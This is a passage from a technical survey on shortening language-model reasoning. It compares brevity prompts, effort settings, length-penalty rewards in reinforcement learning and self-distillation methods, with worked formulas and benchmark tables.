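The TALE-EP budget prompt had opposite effects on the reasoning length of two Qwen3 models. On GSM8K, it increased the 4-billion-parameter thinking model's reasoning from 1,253 tokens to 4,295. Qwen3-14B followed the prompt almost fully, cutting its reasoning from 1,399 tokens to 94. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen3-14B cut its reasoning from about 13,300 tokens to 950, and its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 16.7%.

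*SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a plainer request on seven open models solving programming problems, telling each to reason "as concisely as possible, avoiding redundant or unnecessary steps". The table gives the average trace length on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and the reduction on a second set, MBPP.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Reduction on MBPP |
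|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2,363 | 2,236 | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 3,839 | 3,464 | 9.8% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 3,282 | 2,890 | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 3,640 | 3,063 | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-32B | 3,136 | 2,610 | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,604 | 2,490 | 30.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 481 | 238 | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Some of the smaller reductions may be due more to models getting stuck in loops than to disobedience. Huang and colleagues stopped each response at about 16,000 tokens and found that at least 86% of the responses that reached this limit were repeating themselves. In their main run without the brevity prompt, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B reached the limit on 28 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, and those responses account for about two-thirds of its average length. A request to be concise won't shorten such a trace much unless it stops the loop. Looping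 can't explain QwQ-32B's small reduction, though, since that model reached the limit only twice.

GPT-OSS-20B shortened its traces the most, even though they were already by far the shortest. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it has a built-in control for reasoning length, which most of the other models lack. One model is weak evidence, but the ReasonIF results fit this explanation. In ReasonIF, GPT-OSS-20B followed only 11% of trace instructions, and never those about capitals, JSON or disclaimers. It doesn't seem to follow trace instructions in general, so it may have learned something specific about length.

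### Settings that work because of training

Many models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort instead of describing it in a prompt. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro Preview at high reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off. It treats the GPT-OSS models' reasoning levels as near-duplicates. Each model's weights are the same at every level, so choosing a level looks like a form of prompting.

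The setting may still depend on earlier training. In *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe how they built one such setting. They shortened worked solutions to maths problems to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, and kept others whole. They added a special token to the model's vocabulary for each level, placed the matching token after each question, and trained the model on 12,000 examples per level to write a solution of that length. A user could then choose a length by adding one of the tokens to a question. Without this training, the tokens would have meant nothing to the model, because they were new to it.

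Tang and colleagues compared this with asking for a shorter trace in the prompt and with cutting the output off, neither of which needs training. The target for all three was 60% of the usual length. The table shows the length Qwen3-1.7B actually wrote, as a share of its usual length, and its accuracy.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100%, 86.8% | 100%, 64.2% | 100%, 47.5% |
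| Request in the prompt | 88%, 86.2% | 88%, 60.4% | 96%, 45.0% |
| Cutting off the output | 80%, 81.7% | 76%, 49.8% | 64%, 25.0% |
| Trained setting | 73%, 85.5% | 77%, 59.6% | 78%, 40.0% |

The trained setting came closer to the target than the request did on all three sets, but still missed it by 13 to 18 points. Cutting off the output shortened the traces by a similar amount on MATH-500 but lowered accuracy by ten more points, presumably because it stopped the model before it had finished.

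Training a model to follow a length setting doesn't guarantee that it will. Tang and colleagues also tested TokenSkip, an earlier method that trains a model on shortened solutions in much the same way. In their version, the tool that shortened the solutions often broke up formulas. When they asked the resulting model for 80% and then 60% of the usual length on MATH-500, it wrote 91% and 90%. They suspect the model learned not to rely on the shorter targets because the examples at those lengths were so poor.

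Developers can also train a model to follow instructions about its trace in general, but this may lower its accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning, overall compliance rose from 11% to 27%, but compliance with word limits got worse and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44% and word-limit compliance to 38%, above its starting point, but accuracy fell to 68%.

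A built-in setting can also make a model less accurate. Tang and colleagues ran Pangu-Embedded-7B, a Huawei model, in its "Auto" and "Fast" modes. Compared with Auto, Fast mode shortened the output by 32% on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. On MATH-500, it shortened the output by 10% and lowered accuracy by 5 points.

Forcing a model to skip thinking is more reliable than asking it to. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models told to "answer directly" may start thinking anyway. Huang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B go straight to its answer by inserting an empty thinking section into the prompt, a method the model's developers use. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, this cut the model's output from 9,384 tokens to 2,162 and its accuracy from 61.6% to 40.6%.

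Effort settings like those Tang and colleagues built use both prompting and training. In the earlier notation, the model samples from p'(y | x, c), where c is the chosen level. The user can change the level at any time, but the model's ability to respond to it is in the weights. L1, a reinforcement-learning method covered in the next section, also trains a model to follow a length stated in the prompt. The big commercial developers may build their settings differently, but some training seems likely, since a label such as "medium" doesn't specify a length.

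This affects how to interpret experiments that compare effort levels, including the monitorability work discussed later. If a model's trace becomes less informative at low effort, that may be because the developer trained it to leave things out at that level. In that case, the result would not show how a plain request for brevity affects a model without that training.

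## How does training make reasoning shorter?

Developers often shorten reasoning through reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which makes short correct responses score higher than long ones. How well this works depends on how the training algorithm compares responses and how the penalty measures length.

### How a score changes the model

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. It handles each question in four steps:

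1. The model writes a group of responses, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each response i a score, R_i.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from R_i and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. The result is the response's advantage, A_i.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

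```
A_i = (R_i − average of R) / (standard deviation of R)
```

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and three of four responses are right. The average score is 0.75, so before the division each right response has an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

When the score includes a length term, the model can learn from a question even when all four of its responses are right. Their scores differ only because of length, so the shorter responses get positive advantages and the longer ones get negative advantages. On questions the model already answers reliably, this training therefore teaches it only to be brief.

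The same advantage applies to every token in a response. If a long response contains a useful check and a page of repetition, the penalty falls on both. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls this "credit confounding".

### Four ways to count length

The simplest method is a cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything after the first L tokens before scoring:

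```
R = 1   if the first L tokens contain a right answer
R = 0   otherwise
```

Hou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned by imitating the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They lowered the token limit during training from 4,000 to 3,000 and then to 2,000, and the model's average response on four sets of maths problems fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574. Starting with the 2,000-token limit reduced the average only to 4,650. After the gradual version, the model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME, the hardest set, so it had not simply learned to stop at 2,000. The prompt also stated the limit during training, so some of the brevity may depend on that instruction.

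A second method puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add "Think for n tokens" to each question, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000:

```
R = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − α · |n − length|        α = 0.0003
```

If the target is 1,000 tokens, a right answer of either 500 or 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the length is off by more than 3,333 tokens, the penalty is larger than the 1 point given for a right answer. With a target of 100, for example, a right answer of 3,600 tokens scores −0.05, which is lower than the 0 given to a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens.

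The trained model follows length targets much better than the untrained models in the previous section. On maths problems, its average length was within about 3% of the target, but long and short misses cancel out in that average, so individual responses may be further off. On other subjects, the error was 20% to 40%. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the model also scored 20 to 25 points higher than a model that Aggarwal and Welleck cut off at the same length, because it had learned to finish within the budget.

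A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a ceiling. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores:

```
R = α · (n − length) + 0.5,   kept between 0 and 1
```

With the same α and a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.65 at 500 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.2 at 2,000. The model therefore gets a higher score for finishing early, and a correct answer that runs slightly over the target still scores higher than a wrong one.

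The third method needs no target, because it measures each response against the others in its group. In the reward described by Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the length term is:

```
λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

length term = λ             if the answer is right
length term = min(0, λ)     if the answer is wrong
```

Suppose a group contains right answers of 400, 600, 800 and 1,200 tokens. Their length terms are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer never gets a bonus, so at 500 tokens its length term is 0, even though λ is 0.375. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.25.

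Adding the length terms to the correctness scores, with that 1,000-token wrong answer in the group, gives the right answers scores of 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 0.5 and the wrong one −0.25, for an average of 0.8. The 1,200-token answer scores 0.5, which is below average, so training makes it less likely even though it is right. If the developer cuts the length term to a fifth of its weight, that answer scores 0.9 and the average stays at 0.8, so training still encourages it, but less than it encourages the shorter right answers.

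This length reward favors shorter responses just as strongly when all the responses are already short. In a group of correct responses between 790 and 810 tokens long, the shortest still earns 0.5 and the longest −0.5. The Kimi Team leaves the length reward out during an initial phase of training and adds it afterwards.

The fourth method limits how much a right answer can lose. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use:

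```
R = accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

accuracy = 1 if right, 0 if wrong
z        = (length − average length) / (standard deviation of length)
σ(z)     = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The average and standard deviation are calculated from the model's right answers to the same question, so a long answer to a hard question isn't penalized for being longer than answers to easy ones. The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a right answer one standard deviation shorter than average scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 ≈ 0.71. A right answer of any length scores more than 0.6, well above a wrong one.

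The table shows how each reward scores the same five responses. The scores assume a cutoff of 1,000 tokens, an L1 target of 600, Kimi's length term at full weight, and α = 0.4 for the sigmoid.

| Response | Cutoff | Target (L1) | Group-relative (Kimi) | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | 1 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Right, 600 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Right, 800 tokens | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.78 |
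| Right, 1,200 tokens | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.12 | −0.25 | 0 |

The cutoff does not favour shortening an 800-token answer, and the L1 target favours exactly 600 tokens. The other two methods always favour the shortest correct answer, so the rest of the training has to keep the model from cutting too much.

### Why training sometimes collapses

A model under length pressure can slide into very short responses that are mostly wrong. One cause is the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. Arora and Zanette consider a question that the model always answers correctly, with scores spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The average is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the advantage of the shortest response is:

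```
(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73
```

The division cancels α, so on such a question a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.4, and the developer can't control its strength. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, response length fell quickly and accuracy also fell. They left the division out of their method, as Kimi Team and colleagues did.

Penalising wrong answers for their length seems to be another cause of collapse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with various rewards under otherwise identical conditions. The model collapsed under all eight methods that made a wrong answer's score vary smoothly with its length. One of these methods scored each answer on correctness minus a small penalty proportional to length. It looked successful after 400 training steps, when the average MATH-500 response had shortened from 5,553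 tokens to 3,279 and accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, responses averaged 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%.

The explanation is similar to Arora and Zanette's. If all 16 responses to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9, so Lee, Lee and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe the advantages as growing without limit. But the advantages don't shrink as the differences in length shrink, so training keeps favoring shorter responses.

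Runs with a very small penalty, a weight of only 0.01 on wrong answers, also collapsed, but this result is harder to interpret. The formula given for those runs has the opposite sign from the one in the paper's proof, so it is unclear whether the reward favoured short wrong answers or long ones.

Rewarding brevity only in correct answers helps preserve accuracy but isn't always enough. Two runs with this reward differed only in their random starting point. One ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens per response, and the other at 59.6% with 591. There are too few runs to tell how often training ends like the second.

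The rewards in L1 and Kimi also penalize some wrong answers for their length. But neither method exactly matches the conditions in these experiments, because L1 sets targets at which the length can stabilize, and Kimi's algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation.

To make correct-only rewards more stable, Lee, Lee and colleagues adjust the strength of the length bonus according to recent accuracy. The bonus grows by 2% per step while accuracy holds up and shrinks by 5% when accuracy has fallen by two points or more. They also measure length against a budget based on the model's recent correct answers. Without this budget, the model would keep receiving larger bonuses as its responses got shorter. The trained model used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500, with accuracy almost unchanged at 88.4%. This has only been shown on one small model.

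Penalizing long correct answers too harshly can also cause collapse. *ExpThink* (2026) tested a reward that gave long correct answers zero, the same as wrong answers, and the model learned to write very short responses. Giving long correct answers partial credit avoided this. With partial credit set to 0.7, accuracy on most benchmarks was two to seven points higher than at the recommended setting, but responses were over 50% longer.

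### Making a simple cutoff work

A cutoff also gives zero reward to correct answers that exceed the limit, and models trained with one in earlier work often lost accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) attribute that loss to the training algorithm, not the cutoff. They trained models with a 4,000-token limit and found three problems.

The first problem is that cutting off many responses makes their scores vary more within a group, so GRPO produces noisy advantages when it divides by each group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead. On AIME, this improved accuracy by about three points over GRPO at roughly the same response length.

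Second, the model stops exploring. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and a token that reaches the limit drops out of the update. Only about 1% of tokens do, but they include many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. When these tokens drop out, the model settles too early on a narrow set of responses. Raising the upper limit keeps them in the update.

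The third problem is that the model learns nothing useful from many questions. Early in training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the questions scored zero, mostly because they ran past the limit. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of questions, and training on these easy questions moved the model towards responses of about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues discard both kinds of question and draw replacements. With this change, responses first got shorter, then grew again as the model learned to use the available space on harder questions.

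Together, these changes cut DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B's average response by 77% and DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's by 69%, without lowering accuracy on any of the five maths benchmarks. The method's headline figure of "over 70%" therefore slightly overstates the reduction for the larger model. A variant with a 2,000-token limit on questions the model usually gets right cut the 7B model's average response by 73%, but its AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

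Liu and colleagues also used their algorithm with other length rewards, including L1-Max. These gave different trade-offs between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than the cutoff. This suggests the choice of reward formula matters less than it seems, provided the algorithm handles it well. The collapses in the experiments by Arora and Zanette and by Lee, Lee and colleagues don't contradict this, because they happened with GRPO's usual division. The collapse in *ExpThink* may be an exception, because that method calculates advantages differently.

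### What happens to accuracy

Whether training can cut reasoning length by half or more without lowering accuracy depends on the model, so reports of this result should be read with some care. The table shows averages over four maths benchmarks for ThinkPrune and five for DLER.

| Model | Method | Tokens before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | ThinkPrune | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
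| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | DLER | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | DLER | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | DLER | 5,996 → 2,735 | 73.4% → 73.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | ThinkPrune | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | ThinkPrune | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

The DeepSeek-Qwen models, which gained accuracy, had learned to reason only by imitation. Almost any reinforcement learning on maths problems would probably have improved them, and that gain can hide a loss from shorter reasoning. DeepScaleR-1.5B is DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B after reinforcement learning aimed at accuracy. Before Hou and colleagues trained it for brevity, it already scored nine points higher than DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B and wrote 43% fewer tokens. Their training then lowered its score by 2.5 points. QwQ-32B, which had also been through reinforcement learning, lost slightly more.

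Nemotron's accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, a drop that isn't visible in its average. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training problems, which they think were too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the loss by taking the largest quarter of training's changes to the weights, scaling them to 70% and adding them to the original model. AIME accuracy rose to 66.7%, and responses were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

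Shortening tends to reduce accuracy most on hard problems. ThinkPrune lowered QwQ-32B's AIME score from 78.8% to 72.5%, but its MATH-500 score by just over a point. With the accuracy-controlled method of Lee, Lee and colleagues, accuracy on the easiest MATH-500 problems stayed at 97.7% with 79% fewer tokens, but accuracy on the hardest fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a 7B model could cut its reasoning on grade-school problems by 90% and still answer correctly, but that accuracy drops sharply once responses are shorter than the model needs. This fits the idea, discussed earlier for prompts, that each question has a minimum length.

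Some rewards make the loss on hard problems worse. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that subtracting a fixed amount per token creates a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a right answer of 500 tokens scores 0.95, while a right answer of 10,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong one, even if the question needed that many.

One remedy is to vary the penalty with the model's success rate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give the formula of one such method, ALP:

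```
R = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − β · length · (share of the group that is right)
```

The share is always at least one response, so the penalty never disappears. In a group of 16 responses, the penalty per token is 15 times as large on a question the model gets right 15 times as on one it gets right once.

### Is there a best length?

Arora and Zanette prove that their reward need not reduce accuracy, while *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty always does. They differ because they make different assumptions about the model. Arora and Zanette assume that it can learn any pattern of responses and has at least one correct response available for every question. The best such model is always right, so the reward can only change which correct responses it gives. In practice, though, setting α = 0.1 lowered DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by one point while shortening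 its traces from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800. The strongest setting they tried, 0.4, lowered accuracy more, probably because length fell faster than the model could adapt.

The opposing argument treats accuracy as a smooth function of length, Acc(L), which rises until it levels off. Training with a fixed penalty λ per token looks for the length that maximises:

```
Acc(L) − λ · L
```

The penalized reward is highest where the slope of Acc(L) equals λ, so accuracy is still rising at that length. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, for example, training would stop where another 100 tokens would add one percentage point of accuracy. With a smaller penalty, the stopping point is closer to peak accuracy but never reaches it. Small models, which can't always find a short right answer, probably fit this description better than Arora and Zanette's.

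But training without a penalty doesn't necessarily reach the most accurate length either. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several length rewards at different strengths. In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with the ALP length penalty but 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens with no penalty. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well or slightly better without a penalty than with the best one. A mild penalty can therefore raise accuracy when a model would otherwise reason past its most accurate length.

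Nohara and colleagues explain the peak by sampling each model many times on the same question. As responses got longer, the model's most common answer was right more often, but its individual answers varied more. Beyond a certain length, the added variation lowered average accuracy more than the improvement in the most common answer raised it. A medium-length trace may therefore be better for someone who asks once, while a long one may still help someone who asks many times and takes the most common answer.

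Newer methods are designed to penalise only the wasted parts of a trace. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* identifies tokens where the model's prediction of what comes next was very uncertain, and treats them differently depending on whether the response was right and how long it was. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the trace into chunks and sets the penalty according to each chunk's role.

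### Training on short examples

Developers can also shorten reasoning by supervised fine-tuning on short traces. These may come from a tool that compresses longer traces, as in TokenSkip, from self-distillation (covered in the next section), or from the model's own shortest correct responses. Arora and Zanette tried the last of these, sampling eight responses to each of 3,200 problems and training the model on the shortest correct one. The trained model did worse than the original model with its output cut off. The method found no usable correct response for about a quarter of the problems, so the training examples probably left out the hardest ones.

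Imitation may also be a poor way to teach a model when to stop. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, found that small models trained on long traces often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit; one response contained the word "wait" 577 times. Fine-tuning weights the token that ends a response the same as any other, and each example contains only one. In reinforcement learning, stopping at the right moment affects the score of the whole response. Models trained with the paper's method, reinforcement learning with a mild length penalty, used about half as many tokens as the fine-tuned models, with little or no loss of accuracy.

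### Which developers have disclosed length rewards?

Several companies have described length rewards in technical reports on their models. Moonshot AI's January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5 describes the group-relative formula above. Naver, the South Korean internet company, used both L1 rewards, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 steps to match a length stated in the prompt, then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where possible, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

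The phone maker Vivo penalised length only in correct answers and adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep training stable, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Zhu and Li note in their survey that the developers of Light-R1, an open reasoning model, limited their reward for shortening to prevent "length collapse".

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, penalised particular words instead of length. Its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct answers that contain words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The penalty applied to the Instruct version, which is meant to answer directly, but not to maths and reasoning responses written in thinking mode. Near the end of training, the Instruct model averaged 0.6 of these words per maths response, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

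None of these reports covers the most widely used models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to use fewer tokens but doesn't disclose whether it used a length reward, short examples or something else. The reports also don't describe Anthropic's or Google's methods, so experiments with the formulas above may not reliably show how those companies' models learned to be brief.

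## Can training turn a brevity instruction into a default?

Self-distillation trains a model to respond without a brevity instruction the way it responds with one, and it needs no length reward. It allows the most direct comparison of prompting and training because both start from the same model and often use the same instruction.

### Imitating the model's own short traces

TALE-PT, the trained counterpart of the TALE-EP budget prompt, starts with the budget search described earlier. For each training question, Han and colleagues save the response the model wrote under the budget the search found. They then fine-tune the model on these questions and responses, leaving out the budgets. The search took about six hours on one GPU for the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, and a developer only has to run it once.

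After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 140 tokens per GSM8K response instead of 242, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.6%. Han and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other. With short responses preferred, the model wrote 150 tokens per response and scored 74.1%, so its responses were longer and less accurate than after plain imitation.

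Deng, Liang and colleagues obtain short reasoning traces without telling the model to be brief. *ConPress* (2026) reports that a reasoning model writes less about each question when the prompt contains several. Adding "1+1=?" after a maths problem shortened the trace for that problem by 43% in DeepSeek-Qwen-7B and 49% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whereas an instruction to be concise shortened it by only 23% and 25%, respectively. The difficulty of the added question made little difference.

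To make this brevity the default, they put three questions in each prompt and split the output into separate traces. They keep the shortest correct trace for each question and fine-tune the model on one question at a time. After training on about 8,000 examples, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 49% fewer tokens on average across five maths benchmarks, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On AIME 2025, it used 34% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The model also used 37% fewer tokens on science and engineering questions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

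Training on the shortest correct responses to ordinary single-question prompts worked much less well. It shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's responses by 6% and didn't shorten DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's at all. Arora and Zanette had also got poor results from training on a model's shortest correct responses, so the changed prompt seems to matter more than selecting the shortest response.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether a user could skip the training and pack three questions into each prompt. For DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, packing saved about as many tokens as training did, but it lowered average accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K by 31 points, while training raised it by 0.9.

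This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of training. When Deng and colleagues collected their training data, about 24,000 three-question prompts should have produced 72,000 traces, but they extracted only 51,000, of which 85% were correct. They therefore got a correct trace for about 60% of the questions asked, close to the 61% that packed prompts scored on MATH-500. Much of the loss may come from answers that the model skipped or the software couldn't separate, rather than from worse reasoning. It would be fairer to compare training with a plain request for brevity, asking one question at a time.

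### From the instruction to the default

BIRD makes that comparison. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Starts, Better Ends*, train a model in two stages, the first of which is imitation:

1. They add a brevity instruction to each maths problem and have the model write one response.
2. They discard the responses with wrong answers.
3. They cut the remaining responses off at 2,048 tokens.
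4. They fine-tune the model on these responses, with the instruction removed from the problem.

In the earlier notation, the examples come from p(y | x, c), but the model learns to write them given x alone. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, followed by its average response length in tokens. CRISP is a rival method that uses only BIRD's second stage, and its results come from Dong and colleagues' reimplementation.

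| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2%, 3,099 | 38.3%, 6,230 | 26.3%, 5,595 |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 89.2%, 2,045 | 50.0%, 5,210 | 34.6%, 4,953 |
| BIRD, imitation stage only | 88.2%, 2,057 | 50.0%, 5,273 | 34.6%, 4,862 |
| CRISP, as rebuilt | 89.6%, 2,102 | 53.3%, 4,938 | 39.6%, 4,577 |
| BIRD, both stages | 92.0%, 1,115 | 58.3%, 4,067 | 42.1%, 3,991 |

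After imitation, the model without the instruction performed almost exactly as the untrained model did with it. This result would be expected if training had brought p'(y | x) close to p(y | x, c), although similar averages don't prove that the individual traces were alike. The full method cut the average response length on MATH-500 by 64%, compared with 34% for the instruction alone.

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did less well. BIRD cut its MATH-500 responses from 2,673 tokens to 1,092, but accuracy stayed near 79.5%. With the instruction alone, the model reached 82.0% accuracy using 1,949 tokens.

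### Matching the instructed model token by token

The second stage comes from CRISP, which Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first released as OPSDC in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*. The model writes a response to a problem without a brevity instruction. A copy of the model, with "be concise" added to its prompt, then processes that response and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The copy generates no text, and this stage needs no answer key.

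To measure how far apart the two are, the method uses a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write q(v) for the probability the model gives to token v, and r(v) for the probability the instructed copy gives it after the same text:

```
q(v) = probability of v given x and the response so far
r(v) = probability of v given x, c and the response so far

D(q ‖ r) = sum over all tokens v of   q(v) · log( q(v) / r(v) )
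```

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training sums it over the positions in the response and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

Suppose the model has just reached an answer, and the next token will either start another check ("Wait") or end the reasoning. The model gives these options 60% and 40%, while the instructed copy gives them 10% and 90%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is:

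```
0.6 · log(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 · log(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75
```

If training moves the model's probabilities to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The model has become less likely to start another check at that point, although nobody has counted tokens or scored the answer.

The order of q and r matters. Suppose the copy gives two good continuations a probability of 50% each, and the model always produces the same one. The reverse divergence, D(q ‖ r), is then 0.69, but the forward divergence, D(r ‖ q), is infinite because the model gives no probability to something the copy often writes. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL penalises a model for producing what its teacher (here, the copy) would not, but not for leaving out some of what the teacher would produce. Reverse KL therefore allows the model to learn only one way of being brief.

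Training a model to be brief by default may have a drawback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, cites evidence that training with reverse KL can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts.

Token-by-token matching only works if both models divide text into the same tokens, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. This limits which other models a developer can use as a teacher, but a model and its own copy always divide text the same way.

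### How the student gets shorter than its teacher

Training on a prompt's effects can shorten responses more than the prompt does. The most likely reason is that the teacher, a copy of the model that is given the brevity instruction, changes during training. Dong and colleagues periodically replace it with the newly trained model, which is already briefer, and add the instruction again. If the instruction still has an effect, the new teacher is briefer than the old one, and the model has a shorter target to match. Training that only imitates saved traces has a fixed target, which would explain why BIRD's first stage stopped at the prompt's level.

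Dong and colleagues give a separate reason for doing imitation first. In the matching stage, the copy can only continue text that the model has already written. If the model has started a pointless check, the copy can make it more likely to end the check soon, but can't remove what is already there. A model that has already learned to imitate short traces writes fewer unnecessary steps, so the copy's guidance applies to better text. Matching uses only the first 1,024 tokens of each response, so a good beginning is especially important.

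The order of the stages seems to matter. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with matching before imitation, rather than after it, its AIME 2025 responses were shorter (3,384 tokens against 4,200), but its accuracy was lower (28.3% against 40.8%).

BIRD's lead over CRISP is less certain. The rebuilt CRISP shortened Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 responses by only 32%, but Sang and colleagues reported 57% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. If the original figures are right, BIRD's 64% is a modest improvement.

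### One model, two very different baselines

FriendliAI's *CRISP Qwen3 8B v2*, a model card (the page that accompanies a released model), gives results for two versions of the brevity prompt and two versions of Qwen3-8B trained with CRISP, with a budget of 30,000 tokens per response. The table shows accuracy, then the reduction in tokens. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

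| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | Prompt, version 1 | CRISP, version 1 | Prompt, version 2 | CRISP, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7% | 95.6%, 38.9% | 95.7%, 56.9% | 94.2%, 21.5% | 95.7%, 31.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2% | 74.2%, 20.2% | 72.9%, 32.9% | 74.6%, 9.8% | 75.0%, 17.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 62.1%, 13.9% | 58.8%, 28.4% | 63.7%, 5.3% | 65.8%, 17.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.5% | 56.8%, 29.5% | 58.5%, 36.2% | 59.5%, 30.7% | 58.3%, 17.2% |
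| MMLU | 81.9% | 83.0%, 26.8% | 80.9%, 44.7% | 82.8%, 26.8% | 81.2%, 22.4% |
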